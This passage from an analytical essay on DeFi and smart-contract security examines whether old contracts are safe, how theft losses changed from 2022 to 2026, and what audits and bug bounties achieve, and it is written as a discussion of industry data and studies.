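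A contract like this is safe only while searching it for flaws costs more than it holds. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counted 33 attacks on outdated tokens and contracts on the blockchain BNB Chain in the first half of 2026, each causing between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars of damage. Beosin, which sells security services, links these attacks to thieves' use of AI to scan old code in bulk. After the Truebit theft, a researcher quoted in Rekt's *Truebit* said that "old contracts are getting more popular among attackers now". The wallet used in that theft had been used to rob another protocol 12 days earlier.

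If searching for vulnerabilities becomes easier, the hazard rates of many old contracts can rise at the same time. The c/t formula can't represent this because its only variable is age.

### Upgrades and changed surroundings

A protocol that has run for four years may contain code that its developers added last week. In *On-Chain Risk Signals*, Parhizkari, Iannillo and colleagues studied 220 projects that thieves had attacked and found that about half of the attacks came within ten days of the project creating new contracts. Some of this is probably coincidence, because a project that adds contracts every week is always within ten days of a new one. The timing alone also does not show that the thief exploited the new code. Still, we would expect this pattern if upgrades made a protocol more vulnerable again, however long it had survived before.

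Parhizkari and colleagues built the pattern into a score for predicting attacks. One of its four measures takes the flaws that a scanner finds in each contract and divides their weight by (age − 5)² + 1, with age in days. The weight peaks on the fifth day and then falls steeply. At four years it is about one two-millionth of the peak, so a flaw as old as Balancer's would add almost nothing to this measure. That seems to rely far too much on age, even if new code is riskier on average.

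A contract that has survived attack can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. In May 2025 an Ethereum upgrade allowed ordinary accounts to run code. Some contracts had been protected by a check that the caller was an ordinary account and not a program. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), also of OpenZeppelin, explain that the upgrade made this check unreliable. That August a thief got past it and stole $85,000 from a contract on another blockchain. In November a thief who stole $3.1 million from the project Gana Payment got past the same check, but had also obtained a private key.

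samczsun, in *Higher Bug Bounties Won’t Stop Hacks*, makes the point more generally. A contract may be immutable, but people can change its settings or replace other software that it depends on. They may also discover that a familiar way of writing code was never safe. samczsun, a pseudonymous security researcher, therefore wants protocols to pay for a fresh audit every year.

### Code that everyone assumes somebody else has checked

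A protocol's long record can also discourage the people best able to test it. According to samczsun, few researchers have both the skill to find flaws in a complex protocol and the time to hunt for bounties, and those few go where they expect a reward. They presume that thieves and other researchers are constantly searching any large, old protocol, so they see little chance of finding anything new, and samczsun doubts that any practical bounty would change their minds.

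If enough researchers reason this way, the protocol's reputation rests partly on inspections that never took place. This is the judgement of one expert, samczsun, who gives no figures on how researchers divide their time. If it is right, it would help explain why a flaw remained in Balancer V2 for four years after an auditor reported a version of it. Thieves may make the same assumption and stay away for a while. But a thief who succeeds takes the deposits, which are usually worth far more than a bounty, so even a small chance of finding a flaw can justify a long search.

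## Whether losses fell across the ecosystem

A protocol's age is weak evidence that it is safe, but constant attack could still have made smart contracts safer as a group. Developers may have copied the designs that survived and stopped making the mistakes that had cost others money. If so, thieves should be taking less by now. Several companies publish totals, but whether these show a decline depends a good deal on what each company counts.

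### How the measures can disagree

The simplest measure is the total stolen in a year. Dividing it by value locked gives the share of deposits that thieves took, which is closer to what a depositor wants to know. Other people count thefts, or look at the median loss, which is the middle one when the year's thefts stand in order of size. Here are two invented years:

| | First year | Second year |
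|---|---|---|
| Thefts, in millions of dollars | 2, 4, 6, 8, 180 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 90, 200 |
| Number of thefts | 5 | 9 |
| Total stolen | $200 million | $300 million |
| Median theft | $6 million | $1 million |
| Value locked | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Stolen per $100 locked | $2 | $1 |

The total amount stolen and the number of thefts rose, while the median theft and the share of deposits stolen fell. Without the $200 million theft, the total would have fallen by half instead of rising by half.

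The median is especially easy to misread. If thieves repeated all five of the first year's thefts and added six more of $100,000 each, the median would drop from $6 million to $100,000, even though depositors would have lost $600,000 more.

### The fall from 2022 to 2025

The most favourable evidence comes from Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, which covers 460 incidents at DeFi protocols from 2020 to 2025 and counts thefts from exchanges separately. Immunefi runs bug bounties for crypto projects, so it has a commercial interest in showing that bounties work. By its count, DeFi losses fell from a peak of $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. The median loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, while the number of incidents rose.

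Deposits grew faster than losses after 2024. The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales* reported that value locked rose from about $50 billion in 2024 to nearly $175 billion by October 2025. Losses rose by only 27% from 2024 to 2025, so thieves probably took a smaller share of deposits in 2025. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reported that successful attacks had usually increased with deposits in earlier cycles. Chainalysis thought the break from this pattern might reflect real progress.

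Immunefi also divides the losses by target and by cause. One category covers attacks that thieves could reuse against many protocols, mainly reentrancy and flash-loan attacks. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within one transaction, which lets someone with little money trade with millions and distort a price. The dollar amounts in the table are approximate and were calculated from Immunefi's percentages. The 2022 figure for flaws specific to one protocol is what remains after subtracting the other two causes.

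| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All DeFi losses | $2,620 million | $680 million |
| **By target:** bridges | $1,910 million (73%) | $20 million (3%) |
| Everything else | $710 million | $660 million |
| **By cause:** stolen keys and other infrastructure failures | $800 million (31%) | $70 million (10%) |
| Reusable attacks | $500 million (19%) | Under $7 million (under 1%) |
| Flaws particular to one protocol | $1,320 million (50%) | $605 million (89%) |

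Total losses fell by 74%, and nearly all of that fall happened at bridges. Losses everywhere else fell by about 7%, which is still an improvement if deposits grew.

Six thefts account for almost all of the bridge losses in 2022. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) reports that thieves used stolen keys in two of them, Ronin ($624 million) and Harmony ($100 million). The other four involved flaws in code and came to about $1.17 billion. Immunefi probably counted those four as flaws particular to one protocol. If so, such flaws cost only about $150 million outside bridges in 2022, compared with roughly $600 million in 2025. On this reading, reusable attacks almost disappeared and thieves made up the difference by finding flaws unique to their targets.

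Even that conclusion depends on a few cases. In 2025, the trading protocol Cetus lost $223 million and Balancer lost $128 million, together more than half of the $605 million. Starting the comparison in 2022 also makes every later year look better, because 2022 was the worst year in the series.

### Why some attacks became rare

Immunefi attributes the decline of reusable attacks to audits, bounties and better building blocks. It shows that these defences spread while losses fell, but does not compare protocols that adopted them with similar protocols that did not. The case for each defence therefore rests mostly on whether it would be expected to work and whether it spread as losses fell.

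Many shared libraries, which developers reuse instead of writing their own code, include a reentrancy guard. The guard locks a contract while it is paying out, so the attacker's second request fails. Beyer found that reentrancy's share of the flaws in public audit reports fell from about 6% to about 3% between 2022 and 2025, which fits the idea that developers were making the mistake less often. Price feeds also improved, and many now average prices over a period so that a thief can't distort them with one enormous trade.

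But Immunefi's figure of under 1% for 2025 must leave out the $42 million reentrancy theft from GMX, which would be 6% of the year's losses by itself. Immunefi may have classified it as a flaw specific to GMX. If so, some of the decline could come from how thefts are classified, because a known type of mistake is counted as new when it takes an unfamiliar form.

Compilers offer a cleaner example. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a sum too big for that space can wrap around to a small number, which is called overflow. Since version 0.8, released in December 2020, Solidity's compiler has added a check that cancels the transaction when this happens. Beyer attributes only 7 of 218 thefts since 2022 to arithmetic mistakes. But the new compiler cannot protect contracts that developers had already deployed. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda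 and Bašović, 2026) traces the Truebit theft to an unchecked overflow in an old contract. The Cetus theft also involved an overflow, on a blockchain whose developers do not use Solidity.

The evidence for published post-mortems is the weakest. Immunefi has a public archive of about 90 articles from 2021 to 2025, most of which explain a repaired flaw or a successful theft. The lessons were therefore available, but it is unclear whether developers applied them. The archive includes an October 2023 review of a rounding error that Balancer had fixed. Two years later, thieves emptied Balancer's pools through a rounding error in a different part of its code.

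Reuse can spread mistakes as well as fixes. Attackers could exploit the Balancer flaw on six blockchains at once because the same code ran on all of them. Some of the improvement at bridges probably came from dropping weak designs, since Immunefi says projects have largely retired or strengthened the designs that failed in 2022.

### From code to people and keys

If code has become harder to attack, thieves may have turned to the people who control it. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, studied 218 thefts between January 2022 and 27 March 2026, totaling $7.76 billion. About half of the money (49.6%) was stolen through what he calls human-vector attacks, meaning stolen keys, phishing and other deception, compromised suppliers, and hijacked votes. Stolen keys and deception alone account for 44%.

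Beyer's totals include exchange losses, so they do not belong in the same series as Immunefi's. The last column below shows the total minus human-vector losses.

| Year | Thefts | All losses | Human-vector losses | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | $2.91 billion | $0.50 billion (17%) | $2.41 billion |
| 2023 | 53 | $1.28 billion | $0.84 billion (66%) | $0.44 billion |
| 2024 | 45 | $1.08 billion | $0.80 billion (75%) | $0.28 billion |
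| 2025 | 59 | $2.36 billion | $1.67 billion (71%) | $0.69 billion |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15 | $0.13 billion | $0.03 billion (25%) | $0.10 billion |

Two thefts account for much of the large apparent shift after 2022. The human-vector total for 2022 is smaller than the loss at Ronin, so it cannot include Ronin, even though Beyer describes that theft as a compromise of keys. Counting Ronin as a human-vector loss raises the 2022 share from 17% to 39%. In 2025, the theft from the exchange Bybit made up $1.43 billion of the human-vector losses. Without it, that year's share would be about 25%. With both changes, the shares for 2022 through 2025 would be 39%, 66%, 75% and 25%, which is not a steady move from code to people.

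The change is smaller when measured by the number of thefts. Human-vector attacks made up 24% of Beyer's incidents in 2022, 36% in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

Within DeFi, key theft accounted for a smaller share of losses in 2025 (8%) than in 2022 (29%) or 2023 (32%), according to Immunefi. Immunefi attributes the decline to attackers moving to exchanges, where one compromised signer can release far more money, and to DeFi teams protecting their keys better. That is plausible, but the evidence for 2025 again depends heavily on Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion of the more than $1.6 billion that exchanges lost through infrastructure failures. Ronin and Harmony also account for much of the earlier peak in DeFi key thefts.

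The evidence up to 2025 therefore supports a modest version of the claim. By Beyer's figures, losses from causes other than people and keys were much lower after 2022. People and keys accounted for a growing share of the remaining losses, but only if Bybit is included. The evidence does not establish that thieves gave up on code because it had become too hard to exploit.

Any stronger statement is risky because a few thefts account for most of the losses. In Beyer's data, eight thefts account for 50.6% of the losses and the top twenty for 71.4%. The average loss to phishing and deception was $126 million, but the median was $6.5 million. A year of low losses may therefore just be one without a very large theft. Beyer declines to say that the ecosystem became more or less secure "in any simple sense".

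### The reversal in 2026

In April 2026, thieves took $577 million from two DeFi protocols in less than three weeks, equal to 85% of the DeFi losses Immunefi counted in all of 2025. Neither theft exploited a flaw in a smart contract.

The first was at Drift, a futures exchange on Solana. On 1 April attackers took over the administrative powers of its Security Council, the group that could change the protocol, and drained about $285 million. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Drift as saying that the attackers had prepared for weeks, using transactions signed in advance and held back. Gattermayer and colleagues report that the attackers then took control of collateral and price settings. Immunefi describes six months of social engineering by North Korean operatives.

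KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that users have deposited. KelpDAO relied on a messaging service called LayerZero to confirm that somebody had locked tokens on one blockchain before its bridge released them on another. OpenZeppelin, which sells audits and continuous security reviews, explains that KelpDAO had only one verifier for these messages, although LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two. On 18 April attackers corrupted the computers that supplied the verifier's data. The verifier then approved a message about a deposit that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

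The damage spread to people who had never used the bridge. The thieves deposited most of the tokens at Aave, a large lending protocol, and borrowed $190 million against them. OpenZeppelin estimates that this left Aave with between $123 million and $230 million in debts that nobody would repay, even though Aave's contracts had also worked as written.

Immunefi reports that 47% of the applications on LayerZero were using a single verifier at the time, as KelpDAO was. After the theft, LayerZero refused to approve messages for any application set up this way, so the lesson quickly reached many other projects. But the attackers also had experience. Immunefi attributes the theft to the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers who had robbed Ronin four years earlier.

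The share of losses attributed to bridges also depends heavily on how KelpDAO is classified. Gattermayer and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the audit firm ack3, counted 135 incidents in DeFi and neighbouring services in the first half of 2026, with losses of $940 million. They attributed $63 million, or 7%, to bridges, but they classified KelpDAO as another kind of protocol. Counting it as a bridge loss would raise the share to 38%. The median loss per incident was only $413,000, and Drift and KelpDAO made up 61% of the total.

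Counts of losses across the crypto industry in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Immunefi counted $972 million in losses from 207 hacks, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). The number of hacks was a record, but the losses were less than half those of the first half of 2025, which included the Bybit theft. The security firm CertiK counted $1.31 billion in losses from 344 events, according to The Defiant's *CertiK Says H1 2026 Web3 Losses Topped $1.31B*. Comparing Immunefi's figure for one year with CertiK's for the next could therefore show a rise or a fall that comes only from the change of source.

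The second half of the year was worse. The data service DefiLlama recorded $742.5 million in losses across 35 incidents in September, which Immunefi called the worst month of 2026 so far. That month, hackers withdrew $320 million from Liquid Network, a platform for moving a token pegged to bitcoin, through what they said was a software bug. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they returned most of it after the operator deployed updated software, and kept about $47 million. The incident ranks among the year's biggest thefts only if losses are measured by the amount taken rather than the amount kept.

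Then, in October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that the exchange found no sign of a leaked private key. Binance later described a months-long intrusion that involved a tampered download and a fake recruitment process, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). The theft doesn't belong in a DeFi series, but Beyer's series includes exchanges, and adding it to his 218 thefts would raise the human-vector share from 50% to 72%.

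Losses were lower in November. Rivas (2026) reports in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* that Immunefi counted $107.1 million and CertiK $268.2 million. Wallet breaches made up 77% of CertiK's total. AI may have contributed to the year's record number of attacks, but Drift, KelpDAO and Binance lost most of the money through people, settings and internal systems that years of public attacks on smart contracts had done little to test.

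## What audits achieve

Developers buy an audit to find a contract's flaws before it holds money that thieves could steal. In the simple model of attack and repair, a successful audit raises the share of flaws that defenders find before attackers do, which is one of the few things that reduces thefts. Audits certainly find serious flaws, but it is much less clear how many thefts they prevent.

### What auditors check and what they leave out

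A protocol's developers choose the auditor and pay the fee. Landsman and colleagues put a typical audit at two to four weeks, though some take months. The fee is usually fixed, so the auditor earns the same for finding ten flaws as for finding none. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The auditors read the code, looking for flaws and checking that it does what the developers intended.
2. They scan it with software that recognises common mistakes without running the program (static analysis).
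3. They run the program in a test environment, where other errors may appear (dynamic analysis).
4. They study the incentives, for instance whether a lending protocol's collateral rules leave room for manipulation.
5. The developers fix what the auditors found, and the auditors test the code again before issuing a final report.

An audit report lists the flaws found, rates their severity and notes what the developers did about each one. Unlike an audit of a company's accounts, it does not end in a standard verdict. Smart-contract auditors need no licence and follow no agreed standard, and their clients may keep the report private.

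An audit covers one version of the source code, within limits that the client and the auditor agree on. According to Beyer, this leaves out how staff guard their keys, the website people use to access the protocol, the process for building and launching the software, and code from outside suppliers. Anything the developers add later is also unaudited. At Bybit, auditors had reviewed the wallet contract, but nobody had audited the interface where staff approved a disguised change to the contract.

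Beyer, who works for an audit firm, attributes most thefts from audited projects to causes like these. He lists the twelve largest and counts nine as outside the usual scope of an audit. Eight seems closer, because the list includes an $80 million reentrancy theft from Fei and Rari, and auditors look for reentrancy. Some of the others may also have involved flaws that auditors missed. In Beyer's account, the vulnerable code in three cases was newer than the audit, outside its scope, or on a path that the reviewers had not fully analyzed.

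Auditors sometimes miss flaws in code they have reviewed. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* reported on Raft, a project whose contracts had a flaw that let a thief create unlimited tokens. Raft said two auditors had reviewed those contracts and neither had found the flaw.

### Audit contests

In an audit contest, many reviewers search the same code at once and share a prize. Code4rena, a leading platform, has run more than 450 of these reviews, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026). *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that a contest lasts three to seven days, usually before launch, and that experienced auditors then decide with the developers which reported flaws are real. Judges rate the severity of each flaw and divide the prize accordingly. Landsman and colleagues say that a critical flaw can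 earn ten times as much as a medium one. If nobody finds a flaw of at least medium severity, the developers may get much of their money back.

Suppose a contest has a prize of $50,000, gives 10 points for a serious flaw and 1 for a medium one, and splits each flaw's points equally among everyone who reports it. Only one reviewer finds the first serious flaw, ten find a second, and twenty find each of five medium flaws. The flaws are worth 25 points in all, so each point is worth $2,000. The lone finder gets $20,000, the ten get $2,000 each, and each report of a medium flaw earns $100. Rules like these reward people for looking where others have not. They give much less reason to report small weaknesses, although Code4rena sets aside some money for those.

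According to Code4rena's own figures, quoted by Landsman and colleagues, a contest has 70 reviewers on average, while an ordinary audit has two to four. Reviewers had found more than 950 high-severity flaws in about 280 contests, or three to four per contest.

*Shuttle* (2026) examines one contest, which ended in November 2026. The prize was $50,000, and 896 entrants submitted reports, so the average entrant earned about $56. Together they found 72 flaws of medium or high severity. Eight of these were high-severity, and no entrant found more than six of the eight. Only 13 entrants reported one of them. The entrant with the second-highest count, an AI system, found 34 of the 72. Even a very good reviewer working alone would therefore have left many flaws for thieves to find, which is a strong argument for having many reviewers. But nobody knows how many flaws all 896 missed, and no audit firm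 reviewed the same code for comparison.

### Whether thieves rob audited protocols less often

Landsman and colleagues (draft, October 2025) studied whether audits prevent thefts by linking nearly 10,000 audit reports and over 300 breaches to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of the protocols had an audit before launch, and 4% suffered a theft within six months of launch.

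Audited protocols had 36% higher odds of a theft than unaudited ones, even after the researchers adjusted for size and other known features, though the difference was only borderline significant. Selection bias probably explains the difference, since developers who expect trouble are more likely to buy an audit. In this sample, 25% of audited protocols relied on outside data such as price feeds, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and audited protocols were twice as likely to run on several blockchains. Both features give thieves more ways to attack.

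Landsman and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they paired each of 1,425 audited protocols with an unaudited one that was similar in traits such as size, type and funding, and compared the two groups. Second, they used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside event that pushed some developers to buy an audit for reasons unrelated to their own protocol's risk. If the push led to more audits and also to fewer thefts, the audits probably prevented some thefts. The event they used was an August 2022 warning in which the FBI urged investors to check that a protocol had been audited. They expected protocols governed by token-holder votes to respond most, and the audit rate among those rose by about 11 percentage points relative to other protocols.

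They then asked whether it matters who audits the code and whether bounty programmes help. They use "top-tier" to mean the three firms with the largest market share at the time, such as CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken.

| What they tested | Method | Estimated effect on the chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Any audit | Adjusting for known features | 36% higher odds, borderline |
| Any audit | Matched pairs | 16% higher odds, not significant |
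| Any audit | FBI warning | Too imprecise to tell |
| Top-tier audit | Adjusting for known features | 45% higher odds |
| Top-tier audit | Correcting for the choice to have an audit | No significant effect |
| Top-tier audit | Release of ChatGPT | Very large reduction |
| Top-tier audit | Mix of blockchains | Very large reduction |
| Bounty programme | Adjusting for known features | 0.4 percentage points lower |
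| Bounty programme | Same protocol with and without a bounty | 1.7 percentage points lower |
| Bounty programme | Release of ChatGPT | 28 percentage points lower |

The researchers conclude that having any audit is not reliably linked to fewer breaches, but that top-tier audits and bounty programmes are. The first conclusion is better supported, although it does not show that audits are useless. The matched comparison is consistent with anything from 18% lower odds of a theft with an audit to 62% higher. Matching also accounts only for features that the researchers could measure, so if developers who buy audits have more complicated code in ways that were not measured, the comparison will make audits look worse than they are.

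### Doubts about top-tier audits and bounties

The evidence for top-tier audits depends mostly on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that developers who already published on GitHub could use ChatGPT to check more of their code themselves, and so had less need of an expensive auditor. These teams did become 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. The statistical model then implies that top-tier audits greatly reduce thefts.

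The estimate is too large to take literally. It implies, for example, that a 4% chance of a theft would fall to about 0.03%. Thieves' own use of ChatGPT may also explain the result, since published code was the easiest for them to study with it. If thefts from these protocols rose for that reason, the method would wrongly attribute the rise to the lack of a top-tier auditor. The result for the size of losses points the same way but is not statistically significant, although the study's text describes it as if it were.

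A separate test that used the mix of blockchains on which each protocol ran also favoured top-tier firms. However, it covered only 192 protocols, of which about eight would have suffered a theft at the overall rate of 4%.

The bounty estimate of 28 percentage points has a similar problem, since an average new protocol has only a 4% chance of a theft in its first six months. Like the top-tier estimate, it is based on the release of ChatGPT. If the release changed both the hiring of auditors and the use of bounties, the researchers cannot attribute its whole effect on thefts to each of them separately. One estimate also implies that protocols with code on GitHub suffered more thefts after the release, while the other implies that they suffered fewer. The samples differ, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but it is hard to have much confidence in either estimate.

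The smaller bounty estimates are more believable in size, but timing could explain them. Nearly 80% of thefts happen within six months of launch, and many protocols start a bounty after that. The researchers adjusted for the calendar year but apparently not for a protocol's age. They also found that a theft makes developers 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a bounty, from a base of about 10%. A protocol that starts one after a theft will usually have a better record afterwards, even if the bounty does nothing.

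Lyandres, a co-author of the study, gives what seems to be a newer summary on the web page *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (2024, since updated). Lyandres calls the evidence "descriptive" and still reports that audits in general make no significant difference, but no longer claims that top-tier audits or bounties reduce breaches, only that they help sustain trust and resilience. The data probably can't support much more than that.

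### What auditors' findings say about the code

Another way to assess audits is to check whether auditors are finding fewer serious flaws than they used to. Beyer collected 23,818 findings that 22 audit firms had published since January 2022. He reports that the share rated critical or high stayed between 15% and 17% in every complete year, but his own figures put it at 22.7% in 2022. The share was 16.8% in 2023, 16.0% in 2024 and 15.0% in 2025.

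Neither the early drop in the share of serious flaws nor its later stability shows whether developers got better at writing code. Suppose auditors review 100,000 lines and report 100 flaws, 16 of them serious. If developers then make half as many mistakes of every kind, auditors will report 50 flaws, 8 of them serious. The share will still be 16%, as it would if developers made twice as many mistakes of every kind. To measure improvement, researchers would need to count serious flaws per line of new code, with auditors searching equally hard each year.

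The share of serious findings also depends on which problems auditors choose to report. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), written by auditors at one firm, compared that firm's reports with those of two others and left out 234 of the other firms' findings as too trivial to count. Twelve firms contributed to Beyer's data in 2022 and seventeen in 2024, so part of the fall in the serious share could come from new firms that report more small issues.

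Beyer's main result is that auditors' findings do not match thieves' methods. Logic errors, poor code quality and unchecked inputs make up about 38% of findings but caused only 4% of losses. Beyer avoids concluding that audits fail, with good reason. Thieves can't use a flaw that auditors have found and developers have fixed, so a category with many findings and few losses might be one where audits work well.

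### "Most hacked protocols were audited"

Critics of audits often say that most hacked protocols had been audited. Even where this is true, it means little without knowing how common audits are. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 protocols in which 900 have had an audit:

| | Audits make no difference | Audits cut the risk by two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts from the 900 audited protocols | 81 (9%) | 27 (3%) |
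| Thefts from the 100 unaudited protocols | 9 (9%) | 9 (9%) |
| Share of robbed protocols that had an audit | 90% | 75% |

The slogan is true of both groups, although audits are useless in one and very effective in the other.

In Beyer's data, just under half of the projects that thieves robbed had been audited (105 of 218, or 48%), but these accounted for about 55% of the money stolen. Landsman and colleagues found that 46% of all protocols had been audited. If there were 40 thefts among 1,000 protocols, these percentages would put about 19 thefts among the 460 audited protocols and 21 among the 540 unaudited ones. The theft rates would be 4.1% and 3.9%, which is practically no difference.

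But the two datasets cover different populations. The thefts in Beyer's dataset were big enough to make the news and include some from exchanges, while half of the protocols in the other study held less than about $320,000 the day after launch. Audits are probably more common among projects with enough money to attract thieves. If 70% of those projects had an audit, the same 40 thefts would mean that 2.7% of audited projects and 7% of unaudited ones were robbed, and audits would look very useful. The result depends almost entirely on how common audits are among projects like these, which nobody has measured.

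The share of robbed projects that had been audited also varied widely, from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. Audits may have improved, thieves may have turned to unaudited projects, or fewer projects may have bought audits.

### The audit as a badge

Most depositors cannot judge an audit any better than they can judge the code. They see that a protocol has been audited, and perhaps recognise the firm's name. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed users for *DeFi Auditing* and found gaps in how much people knew about, used and trusted audits.

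An audit firm can improve its reputation without doing better audits. Knechel, Maex and Park (2025), in *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, found that the market values an audit more when the auditor has a strong reputation, and that auditors gain reputation both by doing good audits and by being active on Twitter. The "top tier" in the study by Landsman and colleagues also measures popularity. If depositors reward any audit, developers have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

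Landsman and colleagues found that auditors lose business after a theft from a client, but not for long. In the three months after a breach, the auditor lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, about a fifth of what a large firm typically held. The study found no significant loss after six or twelve months. These figures come from only six firms, so they are rough.

How an auditor responds to a breach may also affect its market share. Three large firms had audited PolyNetwork before the 2021 theft. CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share dipped and then recovered. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from 15–20% to below 5%. Knechel and colleagues found that a breach also hurts the auditor's other recent clients, who may have done nothing wrong. This gives clients a reason to care which firm they hire, but only if they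 can tell careful firms from careless ones beforehand.

Thefts lead other developers to pay for more auditing. After six very large thefts, new protocols that relied on outside data became 5.1 percentage points more likely to hire a top-tier audit firm, relative to other new protocols. This is some of the better evidence that developers learn from attacks on other projects. The argument that constant attack makes software safer depends on such learning. It remains uncertain whether the extra audits made those protocols safer.

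### Auditing again every year

Audits would expire after a year under samczsun's proposal, as some security certificates do in other industries. Each yearly audit would cover everything a protocol is running, not only the latest change. Balancer V2 shows why this breadth matters, since several firms had reviewed parts of it.

samczsun's argument about money is a comparison with bug bounties. A protocol that promises a large bounty has to keep that sum available in case somebody reports a critical flaw, and it cannot spend it on anything else. The same sum could pay for several re-audits over a few years. Each would guarantee the attention of skilled people, who could report any number of flaws for the one fee.

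samczsun gives no prices, and public ones are scarce. TechBullion's *Smart Contract Security Auditing Becomes a US Specialist Profession* cites a 24-week engagement in 2024 between OpenZeppelin and the lending protocol Venus for $554,400, or $23,100 a week. At that rate, a four-week re-audit would cost about $92,000. Suppose that a protocol has a 2% chance each year of losing all its deposits and that a re-audit would halve it. The re-audit then saves 1% of deposits a year on average, so it is worth the price for a protocol holding more than about $9 million. Small protocols could not justify it. The halving is a guess, since there seems to be no study of what re-audits prevent.

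As samczsun points out, a protocol must pay from its own treasury to protect its users' deposits, since it cannot spend the deposits themselves, and the treasury does not necessarily grow when deposits do. A protocol can therefore hold far more than $9 million in deposits and still struggle to pay for a yearly audit. If the contract is immutable, auditors who find a flaw can only help users get their money out.

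## When bug bounties work

An audit ends after a few weeks, but a bug bounty can run for as long as the protocol does. Anyone may look for flaws, and the developers pay only for real ones. A bounty can rarely pay as much as a theft would, so it depends on people who would rather not steal.

### From report to payment

Developers publish a list of the contracts the bounty covers and the reward for each level of severity. At Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, a minor flaw earned up to $2,500 and a critical one up to $10 million, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, usually through a platform such as Immunefi, with enough detail for the developers to reproduce it. The developers then confirm the flaw, fix it and pay the finder. Until then, Immunefi forbids finders to reveal the flaw, or even that they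 have reported one. One of its programmes requires government identification from finders of critical flaws and excludes residents of certain sanctioned countries.

Developers do not want to pay for a flaw they haven't checked, so the finder has to hand it over before being paid. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues argue in *Enter the Hydra* (2018) that this mutual distrust discourages people from looking for flaws.

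The best-known payout went to a researcher called satya0x, who reported a flaw in Wormhole on 24 February 2022. The flaw could have frozen users' money, according to ForkLog. Wormhole fixed it quickly, and on 20 May Immunefi announced a $10 million payment, then the largest on record. Aurora, another blockchain project, paid $6 million that year for a flaw that put up to $200 million at risk, according to Blockworks' *$6M Bounty Paid to White Hat Hacker Likely Averts Sizable DeFi Hack*. The exchange Uniswap offered even more in November 2024, up to $15.5 million, as McGrath (2024) reported in *Uniswap offers biggest-ever ‘bug bounty,’ promises up to $15.5 million*.

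*Best Web3 Bug Bounties for 2027*, a guide from the rival platform Sherlock, reports that Immunefi has more than 650 active programmes and has paid out over $110 million to date. In July 2026, Immunefi paid $2.32 million for confirmed flaws, while the crypto industry lost about $110 million to hacks, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). Those two figures can't show whether the bounties were good value, because nobody knows how much thieves would have stolen through the reported flaws.

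### Why a bounty cannot outbid theft

Suppose that somebody who cares only about money has found a flaw. Let B be the bounty, L the amount a thief could take, p the chance of getting away with it, and F the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how costly the thief would find it. Reporting the flaw pays better than using it if

B > pL − F

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million in deposits and has $5 million in its own treasury, and a thief has a 30% chance of keeping the loot. Before any penalty, the theft is worth $30 million on average, so a bounty equal to the entire treasury would still be $25 million short. The expected penalty would have to cover the difference. Even if every failed theft ended in arrest, the thief would have to consider arrest as bad as losing about $36 million for the bounty to be the better choice.

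At the same odds and with no penalty, a $5 million bounty pays more than theft would on average only when there is less than about $17 million to steal. Aurora paid 3% of the sum at risk, so, leaving penalties aside, reporting paid more only for someone with less than a 3% chance of keeping the money. The finder reported the bug anyway, as many people would. Some finders are honest, and others fear prison or want a career in security.

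A bounty can be useful even if it changes no thief's mind, because it can pay honest people to search when they would otherwise be doing something else. Suppose a researcher could earn $20,000 in a month of ordinary work. With a $5 million bounty on offer, a month of searching pays better on average if the chance of finding a critical flaw is above 0.4%. Without the bounty, searching never makes financial sense. In the model of attack and repair, the extra searching raises the rate at which friends find flaws and so reduces thefts.

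The thief in this example, however, can expect $30 million from a flaw, and so will search for a month if the chance of success is above 0.07%. Only thieves have a financial reason to look for flaws across a wide range of difficulty, and the flaws left in a protocol that has already fixed its easier ones may well fall in that range. Landsman and colleagues tried to measure whether bounties reduce thefts, but their results are too uncertain to show how much this difference in incentives matters in practice.

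### Would larger bounties help?

samczsun disputes the common claim that a larger bounty would have saved a well-audited protocol that lost its deposits, partly because the treasury that pays bounties doesn't necessarily grow with deposits. Users are unlikely to let developers pay a bounty out of deposits before a theft. They accept this only once a thief has the money and they must choose between losing 10% and losing everything.

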